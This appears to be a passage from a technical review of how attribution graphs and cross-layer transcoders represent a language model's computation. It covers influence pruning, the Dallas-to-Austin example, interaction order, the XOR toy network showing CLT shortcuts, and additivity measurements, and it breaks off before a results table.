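In a small graph with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature gets all its input from "Dallas". A "say Austin" feature gets 0.6 of its input from "Texas" and 0.4 from "capital". The output gets 0.5 from "say Austin", 0.2 directly from "Dallas" and 0.3 directly from "capital". The influence of "Dallas" on the output is then $0.2 + 1 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and that of "capital" is $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

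A feature can have a large influence on the output without affecting it, because taking absolute values prevents opposing paths from cancelling. For example, if two features both copy $x$ and the output is their difference, $x$ has an influence of 1 even though changing it never changes the output.

Researchers use influence to prune the graph. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, *Circuit Tracing* compares four settings:

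| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that the remaining graph accounts for. The rest comes from error nodes and pruned nodes. A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence from prompt to output that runs entirely along explained paths.

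### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand. In their graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. "Capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin". The researchers found that the model also uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

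The graph describes the replacement model, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tests it on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" instead made Haiku give answers that were not capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento".

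The same intermediate step appears in open models. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, built graphs for 100 two-step questions on Gemma-2-2B and had a language model group the features, which produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. The researchers found such features by hand in two more. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely. *MicroLens* (2026) reads words from the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B without building a graph. At the last token of the Dallas prompt, "Texas" becomes readable at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the "Dallas" token again changes the answer to "Sacramento".

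These tests are good evidence that the models use the state as an intermediate step. But they do not show a joint term for "Texas" and "capital", because a purely additive score could give the same results. Suppose "Texas" adds 4 to the scores of Austin and Houston, and "capital" adds 4 to the scores of Austin and Sacramento. Austin then has the highest score, 8. Reversing the sign of the "Texas" contribution puts Sacramento first with 4, so the answer is another state's capital. Reversing "capital" instead puts Houston first, so the answer is not a capital. If "California" replaces "Texas" and adds 4 to Sacramento, Sacramento has the highest score, 8.

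### Equal edges with and without an interaction

Two units can have identical edges on a prompt even though only one of them contains an interaction. Let $a$ and $b$ be on-off features that are both on in the prompt, and compare $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ with $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$:

| | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from each feature | 1 | 1 |
| Influence of each feature on the unit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
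| Slope in each feature | 1 | 1 |
| Value with both on | 1 | 2 |
| Value with only one on | 0 | 1 |
| Value with neither on | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | $1-0-0+0 = 1$ | $2-1-1+0 = 0$ |

The AND and the plain sum differ only in their biases. For a single unit, one could look up the bias, but a path through a real graph passes through many thresholds, each with input from many other features.

The strength of a path is an unsigned share of the input along one route. A gradient is the output's response to a very small change in one feature. If attention and normalisation stay frozen, we can compute it by adding up the signed direct weights along all paths. A joint term in the Fourier expansion depends on the function's values at several different settings, and its coefficient here is 1/4 for the AND unit and 0 for the sum. Second derivatives at the prompt would not distinguish the two units either,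 because both are exactly linear near $a = b = 1$.

Path length is also unrelated to interaction order. Three features that copy one another in sequence form a long path of order one, while a single AND unit can have order 50. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the computational graph.

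### Measuring the joint term

Measuring the interaction of two features takes four runs of the model: one with both features, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. On the Dallas prompt, one could measure Austin's score with "Texas" and "capital" both present, with each removed separately, and with both removed. In the additive example above, the interaction is $8 - 4 - 4 + 0 = 0$. If Austin gained its 8 points only when both features were present, the interaction would be $8 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 8$.

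Four runs measure the interaction between two features at only one setting of the other features, and even at that setting there can be many pairs to test. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) computed a graph of 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B. These features form 697,971 pairs. They sorted 458 of the features into eight groups, which form only 28 pairs.

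The measured interaction also depends on the choice of ablation. Experimenters often reverse a feature's sign instead of setting it to zero, because zeroing it changes the output too little. Reversing signs is reasonable for testing whether a path exists, but it can create a false interaction. For example, if both inputs of $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ are 1 when active, and we replace neither, only $a$, only $b$, or both with $-1$, the outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The interaction is then 2, even though the unit is additive in its normal inputs.

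A similar problem arises if one feature feeds the other. If $b$ copies $a$ and the output copies $b$, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, and removing both also gives 0. The calculation gives an interaction of 1, although the output has order one in $a$. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which measures interactions between pairs of edges, notes that changing a downstream edge can overwrite the effect of an upstream one. To measure end-to-end order, one should therefore compare features at the same starting layer.

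Birardi and Paulo made combined interventions of this general kind. For 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, they suppressed features of the original state and amplified features of the target state. They did this for city, state and capital features, alone and in every combination. Four of the seven combinations give the interaction of the state and capital swaps when the city features are also swapped:

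| Features swapped | Target capital named | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| City | 8.3% | −1.26 |
| City and state | 15.8% | 1.71 |
| City and capital | 15.9% | 0.58 |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% | 2.86 |

The margin is the target capital's largest lead over the best competing capital while the model generates its answer. The interaction is $31.5 - 15.8 - 15.9 + 8.3 = 8.1$ percentage points for the success rate and $2.86 - 1.71 - 0.58 - 1.26 = -0.69$ for the margin. The swaps therefore reinforce each other when measured by success rate but partly overlap when measured by margin. This can happen because success requires the target to pass a threshold, and a threshold can create an interaction that the scores lack. These are averages, so interactions that differ between pairs of states may cancel. The amplification was also far stronger than normal activity.

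Joint ablation can also uncover redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must choose the correct one of two names. The model's lead for the correct name is normally 2.57. The effects of removing eleven attention heads one at a time add up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together lowers the lead by 1.30. Some of these heads are backups that matter more when the main ones are missing. For eleven randomly chosen heads, the individual effects add up to roughly the joint effect.

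Bushnaq and colleagues searched for joint effects more aggressively. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into small parts, and trained the split so that one could remove any combination of parts a prompt doesn't need. They then searched for the most damaging combination. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Parts that seem unimportant can therefore have a drastic effect together. The researchers consider such combinations extremely rare, so these combinations matter more for worst-case claims than for an order averaged over typical inputs.

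### Predicted and measured effects

*Circuit Tracing* tests how well graphs predict the effects of removing single features. The researchers ablated each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The influence of one feature on another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the size of this change. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength did.

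A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 0.72 means that the graphs are fairly good at identifying the larger effects, but it does not measure how accurately they predict the sizes of those effects. Like the Jacobian tests, the experiments change one feature at a time, so they can miss strong interactions. Part of the agreement is also automatic, because the experiments freeze attention and hold MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which nearly guarantees that direct effects match the graph. The agreement is therefore mainly informative for effects on later steps.

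The researchers also perturbed the original model and the replacement model for that prompt in the same way, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of this error comes from the difference in direction, because with a cosine of 0.8, even ideal rescaling would leave an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

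The discrepancies compound over further layers. The predicted direction of the change gets worse gradually, but its predicted size can be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation is one reason. A graph can therefore be a reasonable guide to individual steps and still predict a long chain of them poorly. We cannot tell from the error whether the graph lacks an interaction, lacks a feature or describes a different mechanism.

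Running the replacement model without error nodes is a harder test. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the cases. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

Later graphs on open models have higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 for a representative graph from the 18-layer model. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't show that the newer transcoders are better.

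A higher replacement score also does not guarantee a closer match to the original model. A 2025 review of circuit research by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others describes an attempt to train GPT-2 transcoders to match the model's final predictions. The divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Birardi and Paulo's results show that influence is a limited guide to which features to change. They tried to change the answer to "Austin" on prompts about the 49 other states. Swapping their automatically labelled groups of features worked for 40 states, and using human-made groups to supply the target features worked for 38. Choosing the most influential features instead worked for at most six, even with about 100 features per swap. This is probably because many influential features are common to all questions about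 capitals, so amplifying them does not favour Texas.

Two other recent tests differ in whether they intervene on the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) ablates single features in the original image generator FLUX.1 and reports agreement with its graphs comparable to the 2025 result for language models. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, apply the method to images and text in Gemma-3-4B, but they intervene only in the version with transcoders. Their experiments confirm how that version behaves, but not whether the original uses the same steps.

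### Error nodes and inactive features

Error nodes make the graph exact on its own prompt, but they can hide an interaction. Suppose an MLP layer computes $a + b + 0.3ab$ and the transcoder learns only $a + b$. When both inputs are 1, the error node adds the missing 0.3. The graph treats this 0.3 as an unexplained constant, so if $a$ alone changes to 0, it predicts 1.3, whereas the layer gives 1.

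Error nodes sometimes dominate the graph. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model refuses a malware request that uses scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. According to the review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, error nodes often block the important paths in graphs of open models too.

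Graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that turn off when a prompt involves a familiar person or a question the model can answer. On a question about Michael Jordan, these features are missing from the graph because they are off, yet their being off is part of why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing such prompts with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without a comparison like this, it is hard to know which inactive features to examine, because the largest Haiku dictionary has 30 million features and only about 235 are active on an average token.

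*Circuit Tracing* proposes looking for features that become active after a single ablation. This would miss a feature that two others suppress independently, such as $\text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. When $a$ and $b$ are both on, removing either one leaves the feature at zero, and only removing both activates it. The interaction is $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 1$, but neither the original graph nor any single ablation reveals it.

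### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph describes the function at one setting of its inputs. For $n$ on-off features there are $2^n$ settings, and a feature's role can change between them. The AND unit appears in the graph with an edge from each input when both are on, and disappears when either is off. In their review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath therefore compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record one run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing its general method for $x + y$.

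Combining graphs from many prompts could show more of the function. If four prompts differed only in which of two features were on, their output values would give the interaction between those features. In practice, changing a word usually changes many features at once, and the learned features can be too specific to match between prompts. *Circuit Tracing* reports twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. To compare such graphs, researchers first have to decide which features to treat as the same variable.

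The published examples are also a selective sample. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Computations with a few clear paths are probably easier to explain with a graph than those with many joint effects, so the successful graphs may make computations look simpler than they usually are.

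## Can a cross-layer transcoder change the apparent order of a computation?

A cross-layer transcoder can describe a computation in fewer steps than the model takes, but some of those steps have a higher order. The end-to-end order stays the same as long as the outputs match, because it depends only on the input-output map. The layerwise order can change because it depends on the intermediate features, and a cross-layer transcoder can leave some of them out. Researchers have demonstrated this in a small hand-built network. Evidence from language models also supports it, but indirectly.

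### Features that write to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features at every layer of the model. Each feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer, like a feature in a per-layer transcoder (PLT), but it can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, *Circuit Tracing* defines the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ as

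$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. In a ten-layer model, a feature at layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10. A PLT is the special case in which each feature has only the decoder for its own layer.

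Training fits all the layers together by minimising

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end into one long vector. The function tanh is close to its argument when the argument is small and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs about $\lambda$ however many layers it writes to.

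### Amplification chains

This design is used because similar features are often active in several successive layers, each strengthening the last. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph in *Circuit Tracing* has a path of length seven that consists entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces them with features in layer 1. If each feature in the path only copies or amplifies the one before, this loses nothing of interest, because such a path has order one whatever its length. It also makes the graph more robust, since researchers can't trace a PLT path back past a missing feature.

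*Circuit Tracing* measures the difference by the average path length, which is the number of edges between the prompt's tokens and the output, averaged over paths and weighted by their strength. In the invented Dallas graph from the previous section, with "Dallas" and "capital" as starting points, the average is 1.8. If "Dallas" fed "say Austin" directly instead of through "Texas", it would be 1.5. The paper gives these example graphs for transcoders with 10 million features on its 18-layer model:

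| Measure | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, capital analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score, another prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score, same prompt as the replacement score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Shorter paths raise the replacement score by themselves, because a path counts only if it avoids every error node. If every node gets the same share of its input from explained nodes, the fraction of influence that avoids error nodes along a path of $\ell$ edges is roughly that share to the power $\ell$. This gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the reported scores. The check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT scores higher here mainly because its paths have fewer steps rather than because it explains each step better.

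CLTs also had higher replacement scores than PLTs, even with equal numbers of parameters, in most of the comparisons on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath review. The review lists as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

In the PLT graph for *Circuit Tracing*'s Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this exchange. The paper points out that if the original model also works this way, the CLT describes it unfaithfully.

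### A network with two known steps

To find out whether a CLT can skip a real step, one needs a network whose steps are known. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is $+1$ or $-1$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

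Neuron $e$ is 1 when $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, and 0 otherwise. Neuron $f$ detects the opposite case, so $e+f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ. In the same way, $g+h$ is 1 when $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 when both pairs differ. Residual connections carry all nine values forward, each in its own direction of the stream.

As a polynomial, $e$ is $(1+a)(1-b)/4$. Adding the corresponding expression for $f$ gives $e+f = (1-ab)/2$, and likewise $g+h = (1-cd)/2$. The output is the product of these sums:

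$$i = \tfrac14\,(1 - ab - cd + abcd).$$

The end-to-end order is four, although the expansion has only four terms. The three non-constant terms have equal weight, so two thirds of the variance is at level 2 and one third is at level 4. Every step has order two, however. Each first-layer neuron depends on one pair of inputs, and the output is $eg+eh+fg+fh$, a sum of pair products. (This holds on the 16 inputs that occur, where $e$ and $f$ are never both on and neither are $g$ and $h$. If one could switch all four freely, the last neuron would have order four.)

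Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the network perfectly. The PLT for the second layer learned the true step. Its active features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and activated only when the answer was true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active second-layer features. It used about two first-layer features per input on average, and their second decoder vectors wrote the final answer directly.

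Only eight of the CLT's 32 first-layer features were ever active, and together they form a lookup table. Four correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and the other four each detect that one of the XORs is false. An idealised version needs only the first four to compute the answer. For example, the feature for the input 1, −1, 1, −1 can be

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) = \tfrac1{16}(1+a)(1-b)(1+c)(1-d).$$

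This feature is an AND of four inputs, so it has order four. Multiplying it out gives all 16 products of the inputs. When the four features are added, 12 of these products cancel, leaving the four terms of the original expansion. The trained features are less tidy, because false inputs activate two or three of them, and the contributions of those features to the answer cancel.

| | Original network | Idealised lookup table |
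|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence | 2 | 1 |
| Highest order of a step | 2 | 4 |
| Units used for the answer | 5 | 4 |
| End-to-end order | 4 | 4 |

An intervention shows that the network does not test all four inputs jointly in a single step, although the lookup table alone suggests that it does. Deleting the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input makes $i$ equal to $\text{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$, and the network can no longer compute the answer. If the CLT were right, the deletion would make no difference, because the first-layer features would write the answer directly.

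The table is small only because the network is small. A network could compute an AND of ten XORs with 21 neurons in two layers, but a lookup table would need 1,024 features, one for each combination of inputs that makes the AND true.

### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at a time, not on how many exist. In the XOR network, this favours a lookup table. On average, one of the four first-layer neurons is active, and $i$ is active on a quarter of the inputs, so if the features copied the neurons, an average of 1.25 features would be active per input.

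A CLT can do better with 12 features, one for each input on which at least one XOR is true. Each feature is a four-input AND that writes the correct outputs at both layers. One feature is active on each of these 12 inputs and none on the other four, so the average is 0.75 active features per input. This assumes that a constant term covers the inputs on which every neuron is off. PLTs could use the same 12 features in the first layer, but they would still need a second-layer feature for $i$, raising the average to 1.0. So a penalty on activity can favour high-order features in either kind of transcoder, but only a CLT can also drop the second step. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained averaged about two active features, so it was not the sparsest solution.

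Lange and colleagues put the emphasis on the price of extra decoder vectors. Suppose one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers. The joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt N ,$$

so while tanh is in its linear range, the cost is proportional to $\sqrt N$. If $N$ separate features each write to one layer, their costs add up to $N$. For an amplification chain over 16 layers, the single feature costs 4 units instead of 16, which is the saving the design is meant to reward. A shortcut past 15 real intermediate steps gets the same discount.

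Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors instead, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs a penalty of $N$. But if this sum goes inside the tanh, the discount largely remains, because tanh levels off. The table gives the penalty for 16 layers, without the factor $\lambda$. The "strength" is $c$ times the activation times the length of one decoder vector.

| Strength | One feature, joined vector | One feature, summed lengths | 16 separate features |
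|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.2 |

At strength 1, a feature that writes to 16 layers incurs about a twelfth of the penalty that 16 separate features would under either rule. This may partly explain why one researcher who tried summed lengths on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. Summing the lengths made the decoder lengths more variable and the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

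### Signs of lost depth in language models

If the argument is right, CLTs should have more active features in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The researchers also trained the PLT layers jointly with a summed loss, but the PLTs had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer decoders and not from GPT-2's activations.

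The write-up also compares attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using a publicly available CLT and PLTs from another project. For each layer, it adds up the positive edges to the model's top prediction from features in that layer and all earlier ones. This total grew roughly in proportion to depth with the PLTs, while nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT. The number of prompts is given as 60 in the text and 45 in a figure caption.

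Both results would be expected if CLTs skip steps, but also if they harmlessly merge amplification chains. When a CLT replaces seven Copenhagen features with one, it attributes everything the later six contributed to the early layer. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists for ten layers can look identical to a shortcut past them.

In their case study, Gemma-2-2B reads the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features produce this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering the model against the verb features changed "sell" to "selling". On a licence the researchers had invented,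 the same steering shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph to the verb features. The CLT graph's "sell" feature is connected mainly to features in the first two layers that represent individual tokens or are almost always active. One would conclude from this graph that the model has simply memorised the licence, whereas the PLT graph suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

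The steering results are good evidence that the verb features correspond to something the model can use in many contexts. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches "sell", because pushing on a direction that controls verb forms could change the answer even if the model had retrieved it from memory. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the PLTs. Neither graph shows whether the two groups of features have a joint effect, so we can't tell from this example which account has the higher order.

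Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested a CLT on a known mechanism. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and Hanna and colleagues had traced this to neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found some CLT features that promote large numbers in general and others that are much narrower. One contributes only when the starting year is 11, and another only when it is between 6 and 14. Goodfire notes that some of these look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons do. However, it chose the features using a single prompt with the year 11, and it did not train PLTs for comparison. This matters because wide PLTs also tend to split general concepts into narrow features.

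### Newer results on a larger model

A newer experiment supports only part of the pattern seen in GPT-2 small. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. For each token, their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring features across all layers, an average of ten per layer, so training determines how many fall in each one.

| Layer | Active features |
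|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 16 | 14.4 |
| 36 | 0.9 |

The last layers have almost no features of their own because features from earlier layers partly reconstruct their outputs. The early layers have more features than they should, given how easy their outputs are to reconstruct. With ten features in every layer, the cross-layer transcoder leaves about 5 to 12 percent of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, compared with over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the extra early features to the effect Lange and colleagues describe, since early features can write to all later layers with little added penalty.

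But the busiest layer is in the middle of the model, as it is in a JumpReLU version they trained for comparison. Both versions' sparsity limits apply to the number of active features, so they don't restrict extra decoder vectors. If unrestricted decoder vectors were enough to move most of a model's computation into the first layer, the effect should be clear in these CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues similarly report that the number of active features generally rises through the model and then drops sharply in the last few layers. The concentration in the first layer may therefore be particular to GPT-2 small or to the way Lange and colleagues trained its CLT.

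Zhuo and colleagues measured replacement scores on 100 prompts but did not train PLTs or test whether their CLTs skip steps. The freely distributed features scored 0.617, compared with 0.577 for the even split. The higher score means that more of the influence runs through features, but a CLT that skips steps could also score higher.

### Objections and possible remedies

One reader of the work by Lange and colleagues argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than $\pm1$. For the idealised lookup table, this test shows no difference between the network and the table unless some inputs fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Let $u$ be the distance between $a$ and $b$, and $v$ the distance between $c$ and $d$. If all four inputs are within the range, both distances are at most 2,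 and the network and the table both output $\text{ReLU}(u+v-3)$. Outside it, their outputs can differ. For example, when $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=0$, the network outputs 1 and the table outputs 0.

Lange and colleagues replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as there are several correct ways to multiply numbers. By their definition, a faithful description must include the intermediate steps. This standard is the relevant one for layerwise order, because even an exact match in outputs cannot show which order is right. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that CLTs and PLTs gave very similar results when they replaced the MLP layers of an image model, which leaves open whether either has the right steps.

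Another reader thought that the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues answered that they would expect the training incentive to make CLTs miss middle-layer features, and that they were working on more cases. We can't tell from one example whether the cause is a systematic bias or an ordinary gap in the dictionary.

The toy network has further limitations, some of which Lange and colleagues list. It has only 16 possible inputs, and lookup tables may be impractical for larger problems. The network also has no attention layers. A CLT feature reads and writes at a single token position, so it cannot compute a joint function of two words until attention has brought information about both to that position. A CLT therefore cannot move a whole multi-word computation into its first layer, but it can still bypass successive MLP steps at one position.

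Besides changing the penalty, Lange and colleagues propose three remedies that they have not tested. The simplest is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a window of five would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. Shortcuts within the window would remain possible. The second is to penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers, though this might force features into layers that do little. The third is to reward features whose activity follows that of the model's own neurons.

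The most direct way to check an existing CLT is to cut a feature's connection between two layers of the original model. The behaviour should largely survive if the later layers were only amplifying the feature, but it should fail, as it does in the XOR network, if a later layer was transforming an intermediate result.

### A memorised data point

A transcoder can also raise the order of a computation within a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he describes as very preliminary, starts from a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

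$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each output depends on one input, so the layer has order one. When most inputs are zero and the rest are random, a transcoder easily finds the correct features. Olah then added one repeated data point $p$, in which the first three inputs are 1 and the others are 0. When $p$ made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature of the form

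$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which detects $p$ and reproduces it. The original layer has no such mechanism. Both repetition and a sparsity penalty are necessary for this to happen, because the new feature saves activity by replacing three active features with one.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorising feature is $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$. For on-off inputs this is the AND of the three inputs, so it has order three. The ordinary features change too, since they must stay off at $p$. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ could become $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12x_2 - \tfrac12x_3)$. This is still correct when only $x_1$ is on, but it gives 0.5 instead of 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both on. The interaction between these two inputs is $0.5 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -0.5$, but it is zero in the original layer. The error is hard to notice because that combination is rare in the training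 data.

Olah argues that transcoders are limited in how far they can depart from the original mechanism because each one must reproduce the model's true state after a single nonlinear step. Someone who had to match a sorting program's memory after every operation would probably end up with the same algorithm. The argument is weaker for CLTs because, although they also have to match every layer's output, they can compute it from features read several layers earlier, without using the intermediate results.

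As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer. At $p$, each output of the original layer responds only to the corresponding input, so the first three rows and columns of its Jacobian form an identity matrix. The memorising feature fills that block with ones, because raising any of the three inputs raises all three outputs. The penalty removed the memorising feature and left the others slightly distorted. Whole Jacobians would take a lot of compute to calculate, but comparing their effects on random vectors is enough. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobians exactly, because he expects superposition to add many small slopes that are not worth modelling.

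Trained transcoders can also make this kind of error even when their outputs are accurate. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a transcoder on a model whose true features were known. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1 percent, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared the Jacobians of six Gemma 3 transcoders with those of the original layers. In late layers, the transcoders' similarity to the original layer was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a small set of the layer's own neurons.

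A Jacobian comparison would reveal the shortcut in the XOR network. When the answer is true, the slope of $i$ with respect to $e$ is 1 in the original second layer but 0 in the CLT, because no second-layer feature is active. The same comparison would flag an amplification chain that the CLT had merged into one feature, so penalizing the difference would discourage the merging that CLTs were designed to do.

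## What order do trained networks show when measured across many layers?

Measuring from one point in a network to its output avoids the question of which intermediate steps are real. Researchers switch inputs or features on and off, run all the remaining layers, and test how well terms of limited order predict the result. Separate feature effects usually explain more than 90 percent of the variance when the measurement starts two thirds to three quarters of the way through current language models, and roughly 70 to 90 percent when it starts in early layers. These figures apply to one prompt at a time, a few features and a particular output score, and each of those choices can make a high-order network look simple.

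### Removing features partway through

The most direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which approximate the residual stream $h$ as a sum of terms $z_i d_i$, where $z_i$ is feature $i$'s activation and $d_i$ is its direction.

In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues remove random subsets of each prompt's 16 most active features. If $S$ is the set of features they keep, the remaining layers receive

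$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i ,$$

where the sum runs over the selected features only. The rest of the vector stays in place, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so keeping all 16 features gives back the original $h$. The remaining layers then produce a number $g(S)$, such as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

The SAE Additivity Residual of order $r$ is the share of the variance of $g$ that the best fit with terms of order up to $r$ leaves unexplained:

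$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\text{smallest mean squared error of a fit of order } r}{\text{variance of } g} .$$

The order at a given tolerance is the smallest $r$ for which $\text{SAR}_r$ is within that tolerance. Ma and colleagues fit the terms on 256 of the 65,536 possible subsets and measure the error on another 128.

The first-order residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, so none of these computations is exactly additive. When the researchers replaced the output with a linear function of the vector, the residual fell below one part in a trillion, which rules out a flaw in the fitting. For 1,000 prompts per task, the median residuals were:

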